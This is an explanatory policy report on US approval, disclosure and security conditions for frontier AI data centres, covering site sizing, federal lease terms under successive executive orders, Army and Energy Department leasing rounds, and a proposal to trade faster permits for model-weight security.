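# Transparency and security conditions for new frontier AI data centres

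## What a frontier AI data centre is and who approves one

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. A frontier AI data centre can train a model that roughly matches or exceeds the best in existence. The largest now use as much electricity as a big city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Building one in the United States requires permission. A county usually decides on the land use and a state agency on the generators, a utility has to agree to supply the power, and federal agencies get involved when the project affects federal land or wetlands or includes certain kinds of power plant.

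Authorities created these approvals to deal with noise, smoke, water and electricity supply. They are also the points at which a government can refuse, and a government that can refuse can often set conditions. The question is whether such conditions can make a developer do three things at the same site: disclose what it is building, let someone monitor construction and operation, and meet security standards. (It is not obvious that they can. A floor plan that reassures an inspector is also useful to a thief.)

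### Inside a large site

The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. One rack of NVIDIA's GB200 generation holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these sites using satellite images and permits. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about a tenth of that power. Air cannot carry away all the heat from a GB200 rack, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers visible to satellites release it outdoors.

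Network links matter as much as the chips. NVIDIA says each GPU in its newest racks, called Vera Rubin, can exchange at least three terabytes a second with the other GPUs in its rack and a little under half a terabyte a second with the rest of the building. A hall with the same chips and slower links could still answer users' queries, but it would struggle to train one very large model.

Frontier AI data centres draw power from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* describes a single building in Virginia with almost 40 diesel generators.

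The usual measure of size is IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment itself draws, in megawatts (MW), without cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT load: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. For computing power Epoch uses the H100-equivalent, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. These were the five largest known sites by IT load in late 2026, from the figures of Epoch AI:

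| Site | Owner | IT load (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

This table will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for IT load every ten. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a planned campus several times the size of any now running.

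Construction is fast for projects of this size. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a project in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, not counting early planning and land permits. OpenAI powered up the first phase of Abilene in 13 months. Delays are expensive for developers. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site about $543 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion, while losing the typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. An authority that can bring an approval forward by a year therefore has something valuable to trade with developers.

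### From megawatts to chips

Permits and power contracts use megawatts, but concerns about AI relate to computing power. A rule of thumb for converting between them is that sites standing in late 2026 have about 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW of IT load.

The Abilene site has about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that it was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW in December 2025. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network, or about 500 chips per megawatt. Epoch AI puts the site at about 250,000 H100-equivalents on the same date, so each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, and 500 chips are worth about 1,250. The figure is well below that at New Carlisle, where Amazon runs chips of its own design.

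A site with 100 MW of IT load would then hold about 50,000 GB200 chips, or 125,000 H100-equivalents, and cost around $3.8 billion. Epoch AI multiplies IT load by 1.4 to allow for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which puts the whole facility's peak demand on the utility at 140 MW.

Newer hardware provides much more computing power per megawatt. For a 100 MW site with Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA lists 40,000 GPUs and 700 exaflops (700 × 10^18 operations a second) at the 8-bit precision that Epoch uses for its comparisons. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, so the site would have roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 3,500 per MW. This estimate relies on NVIDIA's own figures, which assume power-management software that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same megawatts, according to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Without that software, the total could be as low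 as 250,000. Either way, an official who applied the rule of thumb to a site that opens with Rubin chips would underestimate its computing power by a factor of about three.

### Capability, megawatts, chips or dollars

President Joe Biden gave "frontier AI data center" a legal definition in Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which offered federal land for such sites subject to security conditions. Section 3(m) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines it as an AI data centre that someone could use to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of its development. The comparison can be based on the model's performance or on the computing used to develop it. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months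 later. The definition is still useful because it focuses on the model a site could produce, which is what people worry about, and because its threshold rises as the technology advances.

It is also hard to apply. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the 125,000 H100-equivalents at the 100 MW site sustain 40% of their peak speed, the site could repeat that training run in about two months. A run ten times as large would take about 19 months. Biden did not define "reasonable time frame", so it is unclear whether 19 months qualifies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call 100 MW "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". That is fair if the best developers always train on the largest site they can get, but less so if better methods let them get better results from less computing power.

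The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, defines a "Data Center Project" as one that requires more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's short guide to the order, also titled *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), lists investment above $500 million as another way to qualify for federal loans, grants and tax incentives. The dollar threshold is much lower. At Epoch's rate, $500 million buys about 13 MW of IT load with the chips included, or 42 MW if only land, buildings and utility works count. The difference hardly matters when the threshold determines eligibility for a subsidy, but if $500 million triggered security duties, it would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

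Power capacity in megawatts is the easiest measure to check, since the utility has to know the load. But the amount of computing that a fixed megawatt threshold represents changes over time. Epoch's doubling times imply that computing power per megawatt at the record site grows about 1.4 times a year, while the record for total computing power grows about 3.3 times. A 100 MW site that opens next year will therefore have more computing power than one that opened this year, but will be further from the frontier.

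The number of chips indicates a data centre's capability better than megawatts do, but chips vary widely in speed. One Rubin GPU can do almost nine times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a rule would have to count operations per second rather than chips. Chips also typically arrive at the end of construction, long after the county has voted. Megawatts are therefore probably the only practical trigger for the early approvals, and a capability test has to come later, from a regulator who can ask about the hardware.

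### Who approves a site

No single American authority approves data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes siting as mostly a state and local matter, with no federal process that applies to every project. Federal law applies when a site has particular features, and a state agency often administers it.

| Approval | Who grants it | What triggers it |
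|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | County or city | Most new sites |
| Grid connection | Local utility or transmission company | Drawing power from the grid |
| Air permit before construction (New Source Review) | Usually a state or local agency, under federal law | Generators or turbines that could emit above set amounts |
| Air permit to operate (Title V) | Usually a state or local agency, under federal law | Large sources of pollution |
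| Wetlands permit (Clean Water Act, section 404) | Army Corps of Engineers; the state itself for certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey | Filling wetlands or other federal waters |
| Water discharge permit | State agency or the Environmental Protection Agency | Discharging pollutants into federal waters |
| Lease or right of way | The federal agency that manages the land | Building on or across federal land |
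| Nuclear licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A new or restarted reactor |
| Hydropower licence, interstate gas pipeline certificate | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | A new private dam, or a pipeline that forms part of the interstate system |

The federal government can also attach conditions to loans and grants. A developer that takes one accepts its terms, but a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately can decline the funding.

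Local officials carry much of the responsibility for approving data centres, as in Cochise County, Arizona, where SpaceX wants to build a campus of up to 6 gigawatts. The county has scheduled a vote for 9 December, and the attorney general has asked it to wait, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

The federal requirements also apply to fewer sites than the table suggests. Virginia had over 660 data centres in November 2025 but, by the Congressional Research Service's count, only 184 New Source Review permits for them, most of them for backup diesel engines. The state had issued Title V permits for two data centre projects. A gigawatt site with its own turbines is much less likely to avoid these requirements, although Epoch AI notes that xAI may have run gas turbines before it had permits for them. No approval in the table depends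 on how well the developer protects its computers.

The legal form of an approval determines how long the authority keeps control over a site. A permit is permission to build or connect something, and the authority loses most of its power to refuse once the building is finished. A lease is a contract, so a government that owns the land can include conditions that last as long as the tenancy. A licence is continuing permission to operate, which a regulator can amend, suspend or revoke. A Title V air permit is closer to a licence, since it normally lasts five years at most and the operator must then renew it. An export approval is permission to send controlled goods, here AI chips, to another country, and it gives the exporting government a say over sites outside its territory.

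### Who wants to know, and when

"Transparency" can mean giving information to neighbours, the home government or rival states. Neighbours want to know about power, water, noise and generators. They often cannot find out, and Axios describes the secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements for visitors, as contributing to the backlash against data centres. The home government wants to know how much computing power the site has, who uses it and whether it is secure. Rival states may want to check that nobody is breaking an agreement or pulling far ahead, and they may also want to locate targets for an attack.

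Many local governments put permit files online, so what a developer tells its neighbours is also available to everyone else. Epoch AI has found blueprints, building counts, addresses and owners' names in applications for air permits. The same methods work across borders. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Outsiders often cannot learn who rents the chips inside a data centre, because the companies keep those deals secret. A duty to disclose information to the home government would add most by covering these deals.

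An inspector's job also depends on the stage of the project. During construction, an inspector can compare the building with its drawings and look inside walls that are still open. However, Abilene had around 3,000 workers from many firms on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI points out how hard it is to vet them all. The racks are installed late, during the roughly 150 days that Epoch AI assumes between the finished roof and the start of operation, when the interior is also fitted out and the network connected. Once the site is running, an inspector has other things to ask, such as which chips are there, who is using them and whether any have been removed.

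### Why security comes up at the same site

One reason is that the model could be stolen. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Biden's order called for better cyber, supply-chain and physical security wherever developers build, store and use powerful AI.

Another danger is sabotage, and a gigawatt site cannot be hidden or moved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that during the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian Shahed drone struck a data centre of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates.

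An engineer showing Axios around a test hall put one rack of chips at about $1 million, and buyers shut out by export rules have a strong incentive to pay extra for diverted hardware. Disclosure improves security here, because an inventory that a regulator can check makes diversion harder. But disclosure can also help saboteurs, since a published plan of the substations and cooling plant shows them what to target.

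## US federal leases: the security terms of January 2025 and what replaced them

The US government owns more land than anyone else in the country, and it can write conditions into its leases that a county could not easily attach to a zoning permit, though the extent of its powers as a landowner is a separate legal question. In Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, President Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find, if possible, at least three sites each where private companies could build frontier AI data centres by the end of 2027, and to put disclosure duties and security conditions in the leases. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. His own order kept the offer of federal land but let each department decide how much security to require.

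### What applicants had to disclose

Section 4 of Biden's order, which the Federal Register published in full, set up a competition. The two departments had to invite proposals by 31 March 2025 and close the invitation within 30 days. Under section 4(e), each applicant had to name the site it wanted and submit several plans:

- a technical construction plan, with timelines, financing and a contingency plan for decommissioning
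- a description of the frontier AI training it proposed to do at the site
- proposed "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter
- a plan for labour and construction standards

The training plan is unusual because it reveals what a developer intends to train. A permit file shows only buildings and generators, and a utility knows only the load. An official who knew that a company planned to train a model ahead of the state of the art would have reason to ask for tighter access rules than at a site for older models. The official would also have the construction plan, and could check whether the building had room for what those rules required, such as a separate entrance for cleared staff.

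All of this information went to the government, and the order gave the public much less. The departments had to publish the coordinates and technical characteristics of the sites on offer, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to take steps to make operators' air-quality compliance data public. Under section 6(d) of the order, the Secretary of Energy was to protect transmission line data, where appropriate, as "critical electric infrastructure information", a legal category that keeps sensitive details of the grid out of public files. This is a rough form of tiered disclosure, in which the public, the regulator and cleared inspectors each get different information.

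The departments then had until 30 June 2025 to choose winners. Section 4(g) listed sixteen criteria. Item (iv) covered the applicant's proposed safety and security measures, including cybersecurity, and its ability to carry them out. The order did not rank the criteria, so a bidder with a mediocre security plan could still have won on financing or energy. But because few sites were on offer, bidders would have had some reason to promise more than their rivals.

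### What tenants had to accept

Under the lease terms in section 4(h)(iv), tenants had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards applied to buildings, equipment and data, and the order explicitly named AI model weights. It covered weights created, changed or kept at the site, as well as those handled "in the course of work performed on the site". On a natural reading, the duty would still have applied if a company trained a model on federal land and then copied its weights to a commercial data centre elsewhere. This matters because a thief will target the least protected copy.

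The Department of Commerce had to identify "available" standards, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the standards had to be already available, the first leases would have relied mostly on general cybersecurity guidance while the institute worked on security guidelines for frontier AI training.

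Under item (v), anyone owning or operating a frontier AI data centre on the land had to sign a memorandum of understanding with Commerce. The memorandum would cover joint research and evaluations of the models at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks. A tenant whose model did badly would have had to keep cooperating, but item (v) did not make continued operation, including training, depend on the results.

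Item (vi) required tenants to report investment from anyone involved in building, owning or operating the site, or in developing, operating or using the AI models that ran there. The two Secretaries could then make the tenant limit the involvement of a person or an investor on national-security grounds. This requirement partly reveals who rents the chips, although it covers sources of capital rather than a list of customers. It is also the order's clearest example of security depending on disclosure, since a Secretary cannot exclude an investor that nobody has reported.

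Item (vii) added recurring joint assessments of the models' implications for national security. Tenants also had to offer the government access to the models for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates.

### The FedRAMP High baseline

Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense one year to issue regulations with "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware at frontier sites on Defense land. The regulations had to include penalties and require conformity with the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The Secretary had to review them every year. The Secretary of Energy had to impose substantively the same requirements on Energy sites, as far as the law allowed.

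US agencies approve commercial cloud services through FedRAMP, which sorts the services by the damage a breach could do. Its High baseline is for unclassified systems, such as those of police and emergency services, where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In early 2025, a provider at this level had to meet about 410 controls from NIST's general catalogue, covering areas such as login, encryption, activity logs, staff screening, visitor records and incident response. An independent assessor tests the controls before approval, and the provider has to keep submitting evidence afterwards.

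The FedRAMP baseline was practical for a lease because the big cloud companies already ran services approved at this level and trained assessors existed. However, it is designed to protect the government's data in a provider's cloud. A frontier developer instead has to protect model weights that its own researchers need to work with every day and that a foreign intelligence service may be willing to spend years trying to get. FedRAMP largely leaves the operator to decide which of its staff need access to what. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, criticised the order's security terms as too weak.

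### Qualifiers, reach and timing

Most of these duties had qualifiers. The demands on applicants applied "to the extent consistent with applicable law", which is standard wording because a president cannot give a department powers that Congress has not. They also applied only as far as the Secretaries agreed that they promoted national defence, national security or the public interest. This second qualifier is more important because it would have let a Secretary who thought the training plans unnecessary stop asking for them. The lease terms had a similar qualifier.

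The order's conditions also applied only on federal land. A developer that disliked them could build on private land, but it would give up the main attraction of a federal site, priority treatment for its federal permits. Besides meeting the security terms, tenants had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of environmental reviews and new transmission lines, and match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. If bidders had stayed away, it would have been hard to tell whether the security terms were the reason.

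The leases were to set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026, but the hardware regulations were not due until 14 January, so a company that met the target would have broken ground before it knew the rules. Rules about servers could still have come in time, since chips arrive late in construction, but rules that affected walls, cable routes or loading bays would have been more expensive to meet.

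### The July 2025 replacement

Trump's Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, also in the Federal Register, revoked Biden's order in a single sentence. Its aim is speed. It offers financial support and faster environmental review to any "Qualifying Project", and a project can qualify in four ways:

- its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load
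- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Small data centres cannot qualify through the $500 million route, because the order sets a 100 MW minimum load for every "Data Center Project". Even if that load includes cooling, it supports about 71 MW of computing equipment, which costs around $2.7 billion at Epoch AI's rates. The dollar threshold matters for the other projects the order covers, such as substations, gas turbines and chip factories.

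None of the benefits depends on how well a data centre protects its models, and the order does not require developers to submit training plans or name their investors. On military land, the Secretary of Defense is to lease sites "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means protecting military people and bases, so this clause mostly concerns the risk a data centre poses to the base.

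*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on the same day, still called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST among those leading the work. The plan presents these as facilities for military and intelligence use, whereas Biden's terms would have protected a company's own model at a commercial training site, whether or not the government used the model. Standards written for military and intelligence facilities could still be useful in a commercial lease if a department chose to include them.

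### What FAST-41 makes public

Trump's order has a section on transparency that uses FAST-41, Title 41 of a 2015 transport law. Under FAST-41, the Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects. To seek coverage, a developer sends the council a notice with basic information about its project. If the project qualifies, its full permitting timetable appears on a public website, the Federal Permitting Dashboard. The council's director can also post a project there as a "transparency project", which the council describes as a way to support projects that might not otherwise fit FAST-41 coverage.

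The Permitting Council (2026) announced on 2 April that QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 in Virginia was the first data centre to gain coverage. QTS already operated four buildings on the campus and wanted federal permits for two more. It expects to start construction by January 2028. The announcement names the sponsor, the location and the lead agency (the Army Corps of Engineers), and anyone can follow the permits on the dashboard.

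The timetable mainly provides transparency about the government's own work. A neighbour can use it to see which agency is reviewing the project and whether it is late, but neither the neighbour nor a federal security official can learn from it what chips the buildings will hold or who will use them. The process is also not clearly fast by industry standards. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene running in 13 months, while QTS expected to wait up to 21 months from coverage to the start of construction.

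A much larger project followed in June. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt complex in Pike County, Ohio, with a "frontier training AI data center" and new gas generation. The complex lies partly on the Energy Department's former uranium enrichment site at Portsmouth and partly on private land. The sponsor is SB Energy, which is apparently leasing the campus to OpenAI. Biden's order was meant for projects like this one, with frontier training on federal land. The announcement gives the size, the sponsor and the lead permitting agency, but no lease terms, including what the Energy Department got in return for its land.

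### The search for tenants

The Energy Department began looking for sites while Biden's order was in force. In April 2025 it identified sixteen and asked industry for information. On 24 July, the day after the revocation, it announced that it would proceed with four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department then asked for proposals (the law firm Perkins Coie lists the dates), and the military departments followed with their own invitations.

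| Federal land | Invitation issued | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 9 September 2025 | Applications due 7 November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | 30 September 2025 | Proposals due 1 December 2025 |
| Savannah River | 30 September 2025 | Amentum chosen for lease negotiations, 20 July 2026 |
| Five Air Force bases | 15 October 2025 | Proposals due 14 November 2025 |
| Paducah | 31 October 2025 | Offers due 30 January 2026 |
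| Four Army bases | January 2026 | Carlyle and CyrusOne conditionally chosen, March 2026 |
| Nine Army bases | 19 November 2026 | Proposals due 18 January 2027 |

Every invitation in the table came after the revocation. Under Biden's timetable, the departments were due to open the competition in March 2025 and name winners in June, so it seems that nobody signed a lease on the January 2025 terms. This is fairly clear for the Army, because DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports a spokesperson's statement that a lease from the Army's 2026 round would be the first for data centres on any Army installation. Biden's terms are therefore evidence of what a government was willing to ask for, but not of whether developers would have accepted it.

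### Terms on Energy Department land

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) covers two areas at Oak Ridge, 95 acres beside the national laboratory and up to 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment plant. A bidder must be organised under US law, operate from premises in the country and be under majority American ownership and control. It must also disclose its foreign connections and those of every other participant in the project. If the facts change during the lease, it must send an update within 15 business days of learning of the change.

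The department reviews this information for undue foreign influence and keeps monitoring after it signs the lease. It can require a person or company to leave the project, and it can terminate the lease if it cannot reduce a serious risk. Tenants cannot appeal its decision. According to a procurement site's summary of the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge documents, the foreign-ownership restrictions apply to tenants, presumably including companies that rent space from the developer. The part of Biden's order that dealt with investors therefore has a close equivalent here, with a firm deadline and a serious penalty.

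Government staff may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. The department must review the drawings and specifications before it grants easements for power, water and communications lines. An official could therefore compare at least some of the plans with what the developer has built. But the right of entry is an ordinary landlord's right, and it does not obviously allow staff to open the racks or read the usage logs.

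The request makes development and construction subject to the Energy Department's security requirements, "as deemed acceptable to the Government". This gives officials wide discretion but gives bidders little information about the cost. The request also bans structures and activities that would harm the security of the site, which protects both the laboratory and the data centre. Both areas lie outside the laboratory's access controls. Because the department is leasing land and not buying a service, federal purchasing rules do not govern the deal. The cybersecurity clauses in ordinary government contracts would therefore not apply automatically, though the department can still negotiate its own.

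When the department chooses a tenant, the return to the government and the bidder's financial capability together count for more than all the other factors combined. The project description and project plan count for least. Bidders can submit a confidential version of their proposal alongside a redacted one, but the department makes the final decision on what to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

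A federal lease can also remove the need for some local approvals. The laboratory land lies within the city of Oak Ridge but is exempt from its zoning rules, although the department promises to coordinate with the city. The department expects projects at the old enrichment plant to be consistent with local industrial zoning. Where zoning does not apply, neighbours lose one of the public records of the project, so disclosure requirements in the lease matter more.

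The Department of Energy is offering 785 acres at Paducah for a data centre, with potential for more than 500 MW of power. A procurement site's summary of the department's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* describes the same ownership rules, a mandatory national-security check separate from the technical review, and a requirement that proposals include security plans. A tenant needs the department's written consent before it transfers any rights to a company under foreign influence. The site tour was open only to US citizens.

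Savannah River is further along. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation. If all of that gigawatt went to computing equipment, the site would be about the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award and that any agreement would have to pass safety and security evaluations. The lease terms were not public at the time, but the agency promised more information about the negotiations as it became available.

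### Terms on Interior and military land

Biden's order assigned data centres to Defense and Energy sites and gave the Department of the Interior a supporting role, finding land for clean power plants. Trump's order involves Interior directly, instructing it to offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites it identifies, under general public-land law, and to consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should receive them. The order attaches no security condition to these authorisations. Interior would have to set any such condition itself, in its rules or in the terms for a particular site.

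The military departments lease under a law that lets them rent out land they want to keep but are not using. Revenue is a large part of the appeal. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) calls for payment in money and uses Trump's thresholds as a minimum, apparently requiring both the 100 MW and the $500 million. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the invitation for four bases, gives its objective as maximising the Army's financial return over a 50-year lease.

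The Army's invitation included a sample lease, and bidders had to accept that its substantive terms were not negotiable. This lets the Army impose security conditions that no bidder can bargain away. The terms are also public, since every bidder sees the same draft. The Army did ask for a security plan, and according to DefenseScoop, each proposal had to explain how the bidder would reduce cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. Under Biden's order, applicants would have faced a similar requirement. Bidders also had to describe how they would consult local people and assess opposition.

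The invitation of November 2026 covers nine bases, two of which, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, were also in the January round. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that these leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army will consider a power plant with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. The power plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it running for at least 14 days.

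The Army's first choice for the data centres is a hardened, physically isolated campus built to ICD 705 for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). ICD 705 is the US intelligence agencies' standard for places where people handle their most sensitive information. It covers walls, doors, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and it requires construction to be monitored under a security plan. An official must accredit the finished facility before secret work can start there.

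Building a frontier training campus to ICD 705 would be a drastic change from current practice. Controlling access for a workforce as large and mixed as Abilene's would probably be slow and expensive. But the Army only prefers ICD 705. Its second choice is a large commercial campus for AI and high-performance computing, for which J News Network mentions an energy-efficiency target. A frontier developer could bid for a lease under that option without having to build to the Top Secret standard.

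## Special Compute Zones: faster permits in return for security

Federal land is useful to developers, but electricity is scarcer than land. A rich company that could easily buy its own site would find it harder to shorten the long wait for turbines, power lines and permits. In early 2025, soon after Biden's order on federal sites, the Institute for Progress proposed that the government shorten this wait for developers who agreed to protect their models from theft.

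The proposal, the last part of the series *Compute in America*, would create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can train one model together. Five gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time, but by late 2026 it was only about three times the size of Colossus 2, counting cooling and electrical losses. The zones could include private as well as federal land, and the institute favoured places with nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or good geothermal resources. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centres would have to invest in enough security to stop the most capable state hackers.

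### The market-failure argument

If a hostile state stole a frontier model, the American public would suffer harm that isn't counted among the developer's costs. Security costs the developer money and slows its work. Because the leading developers are racing each other, one that protects itself against state hackers may fall behind rivals that do not. Each therefore has a reason to hold back on security. The institute proposes rewarding secure developers with something valuable enough to make up for the lost time.

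The institute argues that companies spend too little on security, citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. The playbook does not quantify how much security slows a developer down, although the size of the reward depends on that delay.

The argument also combines two problems that need different solutions. The first is that even a developer with no rivals would spend too little on security, because the public would bear much of the loss from a theft. The second is the race between developers, which makes this worse. A rule binding every developer equally would remove the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, without any reward. The institute wanted steps that a president could take without Congress, which is probably why it proposed a bargain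 instead. A voluntary bargain only ends the race if nearly all the leading developers join. If one stays out, the others face much the same pressure as before, and the developer with the weakest security has the most to gain from staying out.

The institute's figures show why faster permits are a better reward than cheap electricity. An H100 data centre cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity cost about $550 per chip a year. Halving the power bill would therefore save the developer about $275 per chip a year, while leaving a chip idle for a year would waste $11,250.

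The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It estimates that a one-year delay costs about 5% of a site's total value, which would be roughly $27 billion for a 5-gigawatt site if the figures scale in proportion. A developer would then gain from the deal if the security terms cost less than about 5% of the site's value for each year saved. Guards and stronger walls might well cost less than that. Slower research might cost more, because the loss continues for as long as the site runs, while a faster permit saves time only once.

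### Priority for turbines and loans for power plants

The institute would get much of this speed from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under Title I, officials can give an order priority, which requires the supplier to fill it before its other commercial orders. The institute would use this for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for parts such as the steel in transformer cores. GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so priority would be very valuable. But it would not increase the supply of turbines in the short run, so other customers would have to wait longer.

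Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The institute would attach the security requirements to this support, since a lender can write them into the loan. It also points to a clause that lets officials use Title III "without regard to the limitations of existing law". It thinks this might let them waive environmental reviews for urgent projects and even override local zoning, though it concedes that DPA projects have gone through environmental review until now.

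The DPA is an unreliable basis for a project that takes years, because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave the next expiry date as 30 September 2026.

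Congress has apparently postponed that date. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, a stopgap spending law took effect in early September. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the DPA, and neighbouring extensions in the draft run to 11 December 2026. The Energy Department announced DPA funding in October, so the powers were evidently still in use after the old deadline. They will probably lapse again on 11 December if Congress does nothing.

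A longer renewal could make Title I less useful for data centres. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031. The Congressional Research Service explains that the bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could no longer use it for a turbine order just by deciding that the order was necessary for national defence.

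The Trump administration has used Title III to support electricity supply, but without requiring security measures in return. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. The Energy Department has earmarked up to $592 million of it for coal plants, a coal export terminal, a gas pipeline and power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The recipients are energy companies, so a duty to protect model weights would not obviously fit in their grants. To bind an AI developer, the department would have to lend to it directly or require the power company to include the condition in its contract with the developer.

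The fund is also small. At Epoch AI's rates, a 5-gigawatt cluster would cost around $136 billion, so even the whole $1 billion would cover less than 1% of the cost. Critics such as Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argue that the law has already become a general-purpose tool for presidents to subsidise favoured industries. Using it to finance AI clusters would stretch it further.

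### Categorical exclusions

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the detailed study for a type of action that normally has little effect, which can cut a review from months or years to weeks. Over 99.5% of federal highway projects used a categorical exclusion in fiscal 2022. Other environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, still apply.

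The institute would create exclusions from environmental review for design, site surveys and early purchases of materials. A developer may now have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this work before receiving any money from a federal loan, because the agency must first finish reviewing the whole project. With an exclusion, the agency could release the money in stages. This proposal is modest and probably the easiest part of the plan to defend, since drawing up a design does not damage the environment.

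Agencies can also adopt one another's exclusions under a 2023 law that remains in force. In April 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, withdrew its government-wide regulations, including two that the institute cites, on emergencies and on classified projects. An agency that wants similar flexibility now has to find it in its own procedures or in NEPA itself.

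### Earlier funding with security conditions

The institute gives three examples of federal programmes that combined money with security requirements.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor factories. Applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing or research in countries such as China and Russia, and that they would follow US export controls. They also had to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes and research data. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take money back from a company that breaks the conditions.

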